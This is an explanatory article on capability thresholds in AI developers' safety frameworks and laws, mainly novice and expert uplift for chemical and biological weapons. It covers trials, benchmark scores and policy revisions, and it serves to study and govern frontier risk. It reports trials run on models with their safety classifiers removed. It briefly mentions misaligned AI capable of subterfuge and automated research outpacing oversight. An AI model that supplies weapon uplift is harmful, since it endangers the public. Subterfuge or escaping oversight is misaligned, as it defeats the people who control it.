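# Expert-relative capability thresholds in AI laws and developer safety frameworks

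## What a capability threshold is and why people serve as the measure

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers a duty once a model reaches it. A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT. The duty usually falls on the company that trained the model, which may have to strengthen its safeguards against misuse, secure the model against theft, disclose what it found, or stop development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable general-purpose models, set out their thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. These also state what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Several legislatures have since passed laws that build on those policies.

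Many thresholds use people as the measure. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), capability thresholds describe "things an AI system might be able to help someone do", or might do alone, that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. The same model may help a professor of virology very little and a second-year student a great deal, so the threshold is unclear unless its author specifies who is using the model and what that person could have done without it.

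### From company policies to law

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, identifies it as the first framework of its kind. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels", as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later put it. It tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable.

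OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework graded four kinds of danger from low to critical: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomous action by the model. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop it further only if it scored "high" or below.

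Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels. A few days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks, including the thresholds at which they would judge a severe risk intolerable. By early 2026, Williams and Freund had counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with such frameworks. They also describe the frameworks as a foundation for three laws: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

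The companies have kept revising their frameworks. OpenAI's second version, published in April 2025, dropped the two lower grades and kept High, which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which also requires them during development. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic has presented some of its former promises as recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

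OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and announced that the company would revise its framework. OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It was still using the 2025 grades that November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

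### Capability, computation, risk and test scores

A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations. A developer knows how much computation it used before it tests the model, and an official can check that amount against records, so laws use compute thresholds, often along with company revenue, to pick out the developers they cover. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released in May to explain how the company's practices fit the laws of California and the European Union, relies on legal compute thresholds. The 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework did list a more than twofold rise in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) among the events that called for new tests.

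A risk threshold combines a probability with an amount of harm, such as no more than a one in ten thousand chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people. OpenAI specifies the amount but not the probability. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

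Risk can also change while capability stays the same. A filter that blocks dangerous requests lowers the risk without changing what the underlying model can do. If a company's rival releases a model without safeguards, the risk in the world rises even though the company's own model hasn't changed. In 2023, OpenAI blurred the distinction by calling its grades "risk levels" but defining them by what the model could do.

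A benchmark score is a result on a fixed set of questions or tasks. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, and a score above one means that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, then weighs all the evidence and can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies. Different capability thresholds need different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports that model's results, has one set of evaluations for High biological capability and another for Critical. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools may later reveal more capability in the same model. Developers sometimes apply safeguards when they cannot show that a model is below a threshold.

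### The five elements of a human-relative threshold

A threshold that measures a model against people has five elements, though authors seldom state them all. The reference person is the human the model is compared with. The task is what that person, or the model in that person's place, has to achieve. The baseline is what people could do without the model. The relation is whether the model assists, replaces or outperforms the person. Breadth or reliability is how many tasks the model must manage and how often it must succeed.

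OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, in the version of April 2025, shows four of these clearly and the fifth hardly at all.

| Element | OpenAI's wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Reference person | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | A novice with some training, as opposed to a random member of the public |
| Task | "create known biological or chemical threats" | Reproducing an existing agent; inventing one falls under Critical |
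| Baseline | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | The internet and libraries as they stood before modern chatbots |
| Relation | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | The model assists, and the novice does the work |
| Breadth or reliability | Nothing beyond "meaningful" | Open to judgement |

The 2021 date in OpenAI's baseline matters because small improvements can add up across models. In 2023 OpenAI had compared models with "existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines, and gave no year. With an undated baseline, each new model is compared with a world that already contains last year's model, so a series of small steps could take novices from helpless to capable without any single step looking meaningful. Anthropic addresses the same problem in its threshold for novel weapons by comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's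 "unlimited access" has the opposite effect and makes the threshold harder to reach, because the 2021 novice is assumed to have every textbook already, and a model that merely repeats textbooks adds nothing.

"Counterfactual" means that only the improvement due to the model counts. A trial could compare two groups of people with undergraduate biology as they work on a harmless stand-in for a weapon, one group with the tools of 2021 and the other with the model as well. If both groups fail, or both succeed, the trial gives no evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, however well it does in virology examinations. If three in a hundred succeed with the model and none without it, OpenAI's wording does not settle whether that difference is "meaningful". It also does not specify whether help with one known agent is enough. Three in a hundred is arguably enough when a single success could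 kill thousands, but that is an argument about risk, which someone has to make again for each case.

A model can assist some people by replacing others. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, involves a model that assists a well-resourced team by replacing a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise need to recruit.

Some thresholds have no reference person, so measuring against people is a choice that needs a reason. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that might pursue harmful aims of their own, depends on the systems' access to sensitive assets and their capacity for subterfuge. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity depends largely on how well defended the targets are.

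### The argument from scarce expertise

Very few people can culture a dangerous pathogen and spread it, and the usual reasoning is that this is a large part of why such attacks are rare. A model that supplies the missing skill removes that barrier. Anthropic's threshold itself refers to the "scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. In 2023, OpenAI reasoned similarly that carrying out a cyberattack is a scarce skill people generally learn from experience, so a model that could stand in for a professional would increase the number or quality of attacks.

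OpenAI's 2023 grades for weapons kept the task fixed, as making a known weapon, and varied only the person being helped. Help for existing experts was Medium. Help that let anyone succeed after basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, was High, and help that let anyone at all succeed was Critical. The danger rises as the reference person becomes more ordinary, because there are more such people. OpenAI's reason for grading help to experts lower was that they already have expertise and a reputation.

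Set out in full, the argument needs something like four premises:

1. Expertise has limited severe harm more than materials, money or equipment have.
2. Most people with the expertise have no wish to cause such harm, and most people with the wish lack the expertise.
3. A model can pass expertise on in usable form, including the practical knowledge that specialists pick up at the bench.
4. Other defences will not tighten fast enough to make up the difference.

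The first premise holds better in some fields than in others, as OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows. In 2023 the company noted that biological and chemical weapons have less demanding material requirements. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons off its main list, partly because the necessary knowledge is classified and partly because a builder still needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which even perfect instruction can't supply.

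The second premise is plausible, but it is based on a short record of attacks and on guesses about people who never carried one out. The third is empirical, and most of the testing addresses it. The fourth looks stronger for new weapons than for known ones because, as OpenAI observed in 2023, defences such as vaccines are much weaker against a novel agent or do not exist.

Thresholds for AI research also rest on the scarcity of experts, but the risk they address does not require a malicious user. The limited number of researchers and the hours they can work have helped set the pace of the field. OpenAI worries that automated research could produce new capabilities faster than its oversight methods can identify and contain the risks.

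### Uneven ability

The main objection to measuring AI against people is that AI ability is uneven across tasks, while people tend to acquire related skills together. An experienced virologist can read the literature, run the equipment, notice a contaminated culture and tell when a protocol is hopeless. For a person, an examination on the first of these skills is decent evidence of the others. A model may have one without the rest, so the label "expert-level" can mislead in either direction. A model might outperform specialists on written tests and be little use to anyone in a laboratory, or it might fall well short of a specialist overall and still supply the one thing an attacker lacked.

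Developers accept the factual part of this. In 2023 OpenAI noted that capabilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate, so it let a rise in any one category trigger duties. Anthropic focuses its tests of automated research on AI research itself, partly because that field "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths". EconoTimes reported that in OpenAI's November 2026 ratings, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra, which was released alongside it, in cybersecurity and biology but fell below High for self-improvement. This is weak evidence of uneven capabilities, since grades in different fields share no common scale. Separate categories address unevenness between fields but not within one, such as when a model has some of a virologist's skills but lacks others.

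The better reply is that frameworks measure a model's effect on a threat, not its resemblance to a person. A model can meet OpenAI's High threshold for biology without being like a biologist, if it enables novices to do what they could not do without it. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses the phrase "functionally substitute" and explains it by what a team could accomplish from start to finish. A model with gaps therefore still crosses the threshold if the team can cover them.

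This reply works well for thresholds where the model assists people, because the user supplies the physical action, the observation and some of the judgement, but less well where the model has to replace them. One branch of Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires models that could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model that did nine tenths of the job brilliantly but could not do the rest would stay below that branch while changing the work enormously. A second branch, a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains, might cover such a model because it measures effect.

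But effects are much harder to observe than test scores. OpenAI describes its automated evaluations as proxies. Those for biology cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, with questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Inferring from a good score what a novice could accomplish requires assuming that a model with the tested skills also has the untested ones, and uneven ability undermines that assumption. The objection is therefore a fairly small problem for the wording of these thresholds and a larger one for the evidence that developers use to apply them.

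The objection would also apply to a newer kind of proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". A general score like this is not tied to any task or threat, so the reply about effects does not answer the objection here. OpenAI partly allows for this by tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do.

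## Novice uplift in biological and chemical weapons thresholds

Novice uplift is help from a model that lets someone with basic training produce a known weapon they otherwise could not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a capability threshold for it in biology and chemistry, and several groups have run controlled trials with people to measure it. Models from 2025 helped novices a great deal on written tasks, but in the largest laboratory trial they made no clear difference to whether novices finished the work. Anthropic and OpenAI began applying stronger safeguards that year because they could not show that their models were below their thresholds.

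### How the three thresholds differ

In May 2025 Anthropic called its threshold CBRN-3, after the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons it covered. By July 2026 it had dropped that name and narrowed the threshold to chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", but kept the same reference person. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, described models that enable amateurs, while its September 2025 version refers to an actor's resources instead.

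| | OpenAI: High (April 2025) | Anthropic: non-novel weapons (July 2026) | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift 1 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference person | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Task | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Create or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon | Cause harm on a severe scale in reference scenarios |
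| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None in the threshold itself | None in the threshold itself |
| Amount of help | "Meaningful" | "Significantly help" | Enough to add to expected harm |

A physics graduate clearly counts as a novice under Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI does not specify whether physics is a "relevant" background, so it is unclear whether the graduate would count under its threshold. Google DeepMind's wording could include a biochemist with little money and exclude a wealthy amateur. Anthropic's threshold also covers the widest range of tasks, since it would include a model that helped someone obtain or release an existing weapon, even if the model did not help make one.

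Anthropic's threshold has no dated baseline, but its trials have one in practice. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic argued for comparing a large language model (LLM) with the most accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. This is much the same as using OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021, provided the experimenters keep AI out of the search results.

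### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

None of the three companies quantifies the help required, and there are two natural ways to do so. Let p₀ be the share of novices who would succeed without the model and p₁ the share who would succeed with it. Uplift is then either the difference p₁ − p₀, in percentage points, or the ratio p₁ / p₀, where 2× means twice as many successes.

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If N people attempt an attack and each success does harm H, the model adds N × (p₁ − p₀) × H to the expected harm. The numbers in the following table are invented.

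| Invented case | Attempts | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, many attempts | 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4× | 6 |
| Easier task, many attempts | 2,000 | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25× | 200 |
| Hard task, few attempts | 20 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4× | 0.06 |

The hard task shows a much larger increase than the easier one when measured as a ratio, but a smaller increase when measured as a difference. If the number of attempts and the harm per success are fixed, the increase in expected harm is proportional to the difference. A difference of 0.3 points is still enough to matter. If each success killed a thousand people, the six extra successes in the top row would mean 6,000 more deaths.

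A trial would probably miss an effect of that size. With about 77 people in each group and the success rates of the hard task, about two in three trials would have no successes in either group. So a model could add a lot of expected harm, if enough people try, even when a trial of ordinary size finds no significant difference.

The ratio is useful when N and p₀ are unknown, as they usually are for weapons, because someone with a rough estimate of the existing risk can simply multiply it by the ratio. But the ratio is undefined when nobody succeeds without the model, and it varies widely when very few do. The unaided success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. If a quarter of people succeed unaided, no model can raise success more than fourfold. Both measures assume that N stays fixed, but a model might also increase N by persuading people that an attack is within their reach.

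### A planning trial

Anthropic used both measures in a trial of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. According to the model's system card, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

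The internet group averaged 25%. People with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and people with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, averaged 42%. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 2.53× and 1.70×. A similarly designed experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model, and Anthropic attributed the change to better models.

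Anthropic's threat analysis had associated an uplift of 5× or a raw gain of 0.8 with significant additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8× or less with acceptable risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

These limits suited the trial badly. With the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of 4× and a gain of 0.75, so no model could have reached either of the upper limits. The 2.8× limit, by contrast, was too sensitive to chance. If the internet group had averaged 22%, the same 63% would have produced a ratio of almost 2.9×, and the average of a group of ten could easily shift by three points through chance alone.

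A rubric score is also different from a probability of success. A plan that earns most of the marks can still fail because of one wrong step, and every participant, with or without Claude, had failures that the graders classed as critical. If those failures are fatal, the success rate may be close to zero in both groups, and the jump from 25% to 63% would be weak evidence of how many attacks would work. It is better evidence that the model supplied a lot of relevant knowledge that the internet group did not find in two days. Anthropic described text-based trials as substantially weaker proxies for a real attempt, which also depends on laboratory skill, materials and persistence.

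### Novices in a laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory study with eight people and basic protocols. It saw no uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The study was too small and its tasks too easy to settle much, and Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, half of them came from biological fields, and nearly a fifth from the humanities or other non-scientific subjects. On average they probably had somewhat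 less training than the novice in Anthropic's threshold, who might hold a science degree.

The study randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet-only group, so the tools it could use were close to those in OpenAI's 2021 baseline. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before they were assigned to a group.

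The participants were given five tasks that together served as a proxy for producing a virus: accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, making a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received safety training and an objective for each task, but no protocol, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

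Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, which was whether a person completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) did so. The difference was far from statistically significant.

The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though mostly by small margins. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, and the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. One significant result among several comparisons deserves only moderate weight. But people with models also got further through the tasks. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21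 of them.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model estimated the effect of LLM access on a typical task at 1.42×, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74× to 2.62×. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 95% probability of falling in that range. Large uplift on a single task is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit and a slight disadvantage both remain possible.

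The trial showed no sign that small gains on single tasks compound into a large one. The same statistical model estimated the ratio for completing the three core tasks at 1.32×, with an interval from 0.69× to 2.35×. If 1.42× had applied independently to each of three tasks in a row, the ratio for finishing all three would have been nearly 3×.

A real attacker's work would be harder than the participants' in some ways and easier in others. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials and treated the tasks separately, so completing them does not show that anyone could have carried out a whole project alone. But the participants could not study at home, message anyone for advice or continue past eight weeks.

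### Tests written by experts

Laboratory trials take months, and companies release models more often than that, so between trials developers rely on tests written by experts and taken by other experts. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists several statements about it. An answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

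By 2025 models had already passed that mark. Anthropic judged that the test was no longer informative, because even Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of the models it was assessing, scored above the experts' average.

OpenAI still uses the test, with a higher bar, as one of four tests for its High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives both the model's raw scores and scores that count refusals as correct answers. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly, so the adjusted score is a cautious upper bound.

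| Test for the High threshold | Expert score used as the bar | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, selecting all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published protocols, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols, written answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

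Astra passed three of the four bars, but passed the tacit knowledge bar only because of the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI is considering retiring the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols because their scores may no longer distinguish one model from another.

These tests compare the model alone with experts, while the threshold is about what a novice can do with the model. To use the results to judge whether a model meets the threshold, a developer has to assume that a novice could get the expert answer from the model, recognise it as right and carry it out.

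*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that assumption by giving novices written and computer-based biology problems. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, each under only one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

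Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison with experts slightly favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Some of the novices also had experience evaluating or prompting language models, which an ordinary beginner would lack.

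Models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same kind of model, which the researchers call surprising. Even on written tasks, the novices did not get all the help the models could have given them.

### Why written and laboratory results diverge

The first explanation that comes to mind is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from laboratory work and find hard to put into words. Some of what Hong and colleagues saw fits this. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show techniques that text can only describe.

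Other results fit this explanation less well. Growing cells was expected to be hard because it requires sterile technique and an eye for whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had suggested the same. Writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued from their own laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so biosecurity professionals should not count on inexperience as a defence.

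If that argument is right and novices can learn the bench work without AI, they are more dangerous than people had assumed, but part of that danger does not come from the model. Whether a model meets a threshold for counterfactual help would then depend on whether it removes some other obstacle, such as the difficulty of choosing the right method.

Another explanation is that novices use models badly. An expert writing a test question knows the right terms and includes the details that matter, while a beginner may leave them out and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models did better alone also supports this explanation. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells,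 so more use of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

The models also made mistakes. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They looked at the DNA task, the only one in which the model group did worse than the internet group. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set, a computational task that should have suited an LLM.

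The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the bench work was the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several components, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

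The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, since people who got the choice right were perhaps more able or more careful in general. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done with better advice. Still, the reanalysis considerably weakens the case for blaming a lack of hands-on skill for poor results in this task. It doesn't contradict the trial's main finding, since bad advice can also explain low uplift.

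The dispute is mostly about what to expect from later models. Those who emphasize tacit knowledge expect written tests to keep overstating the danger, however high the scores climb. Rodriguez and colleagues expect uplift to rise, because models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found and cope better with poorly worded questions. Their checks on newer models make this more likely, at least for the parts of the work that people do at a screen. But they tested the models' advice, not people following it. Hong's and Zhang's trials both used models from around mid-2025, so neither estimates what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

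### Applying the thresholds

Anthropic first applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter set of safeguards, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before most of this evidence existed. It stated that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat a model as past the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

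The evidence in the system card was mixed. Besides the planning trial, Anthropic had the model perform two sets of long virology tasks by itself. Counting the best of five attempts, Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one set, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 capability, and 0.72 on the other, within the range that called for more evaluation. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for its predecessor and the 27 that would have caused concern.

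The virology test can't have been decisive, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts and Anthropic had released it under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4 also stayed under ASL-2. The combination of the planning trial, the long tasks and the specialists' reports set Opus 4 apart.

ASL-3 added automated classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous material. It also added security against theft of the model by capable criminals and other non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing these measures when its best model did not yet need them. Early preparation matters under such a rule because a company with no safeguards ready has a strong reason to find that its model is safely below the threshold.

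OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In June 2025 its executives predicted that coming models would reach High in biology, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 17 July the company released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and for the first time treated a system as High in this category. OpenAI called the step a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

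The basis for the classification had changed little by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. As a precaution, OpenAI again treated the model as High, citing the three written tests it had passed. The company named laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as one of the main bottlenecks for novices, and said further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was also classified as High.

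Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, safeguards no longer depend in the same way on a new finding about each model. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against non-novel weapons. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that using or stealing a model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. A developer with good safeguards could meet that standard even if the model would give novices a great deal of help without them.

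## Expert uplift and the threshold for novel weapons

Expert uplift is help from a model that lets a specialist or a state programme produce something more dangerous than they otherwise could. OpenAI and Anthropic each set a capability threshold for expert uplift in biology and chemistry, above their threshold for novices. In November 2026 both companies released models they judged to be below their own expert thresholds. Anthropic's judgment depends mainly on the opinions of a small number of experts, because controlled trials of expert uplift are very hard to run.

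### What the upper thresholds cover

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology and chemistry in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the necessary equipment. In the second case, the threat does not have to be new.

A model crosses Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, if it would let a well-resourced team design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting the world-leading specialist they would otherwise need. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts the number of such specialists at perhaps hundreds. It describes the team as having, for example, millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes.

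Far fewer people could attempt a novel weapon than a known one, but each success could do far more harm. Suppose, as an invented example, five teams try, a model raises each team's chance of success by two percentage points, and each success kills a million people. The model then adds 0.1 expected successes and 100,000 expected deaths. A small increase in a few teams' chances of success can therefore matter more than a large increase in what novices can do.

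### From state programmes to scarce specialists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) introduced the threshold under the name CBRN-4. It gave three examples of the help this covered: designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers. Anthropic expected models that reached the threshold to need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this wording in a general rewrite, and Anthropic changed it again three months later.

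| | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026), kept in 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team |
| Task | Develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons | Design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon from start to finish |
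| Minimum harm | None stated | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | None stated | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Amount of help | "Substantially uplift" | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 two days after version 3.3 took effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model described the new wording as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold", while the policy's changelog uses the word "revises". ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policy clauses, reproduces the system card passage.

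In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new threshold strictly harder to pass and therefore a weakening of the policy. He argued that other kinds of help no longer count, and that Anthropic simply assumes a shortage of leading specialists is the only barrier that matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that the revision makes the threshold harder to pass. Anthropic had treated Opus 4.8 as no more capable than an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, although Opus did better on two of the chemical and biological tests. The analysis questions whether Anthropic was right not to run new evaluations when the threshold had just changed.

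"Strictly" is a little too strong because the newer threshold lowered the minimum harm. A model that replaced a leading specialist in a project on the scale of COVID-19 would cross the newer threshold but not version 3.0's. Anthropic's use of the word "clarification" has some support, since version 3.0 had the heading "Novel chemical/biological weapons production", although the text under it did not require novelty.

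But the amount of help required clearly went up, and this mattered within weeks because models were near the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the wording of version 3.0. Mythos 5 might still have been below the older threshold, if its help did not extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19, but Anthropic would have had to argue that.

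The practical effect was smaller than the change in wording suggests. Anthropic extended its safeguards for Mythos 5 to cover more biology research with both peaceful and harmful uses, which is much of what it promises in its policy for a model that does cross the threshold. In the policy, Anthropic also promises work on specific threat pathways, with recommendations to governments. It recommends security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels but does not promise it.

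### Why expert uplift is harder to test

The design of the novice trials does not carry over well to experts.

The most obvious problem is finding enough participants. A direct test of Anthropic's threshold would compare teams that include a leading specialist with teams that have the model instead. Hong and colleagues enrolled 153 novices in their laboratory trial and still could not rule out a sizeable effect. If there are only a few hundred leading specialists, a trial with 75 of them would take much of the field away from its work for months. Each team would also count as only one observation, regardless of its size.

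Tests of uplift on novel weapons also lack a known answer to grade against. In the novice trial, assessors could check samples for a harmless virus. A novel design has no reference protocol, and the only conclusive test would be to build the weapon, which nobody should do. Graders therefore have to judge whether a plan looks as though it would work.

The graders may know less than the model about parts of the plan. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, made mistakes that "require significant expertise to catch". A grader who misses such a mistake will score the plan too high, and one who fails to recognise a good original idea will score it too low. Both errors probably become more common as models improve.

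### Expert opinion, graded plans and design tasks

Anthropic uses expert red-teaming, expert-graded planning exercises, and computer-based design tasks instead of a trial. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 has the most detailed results.

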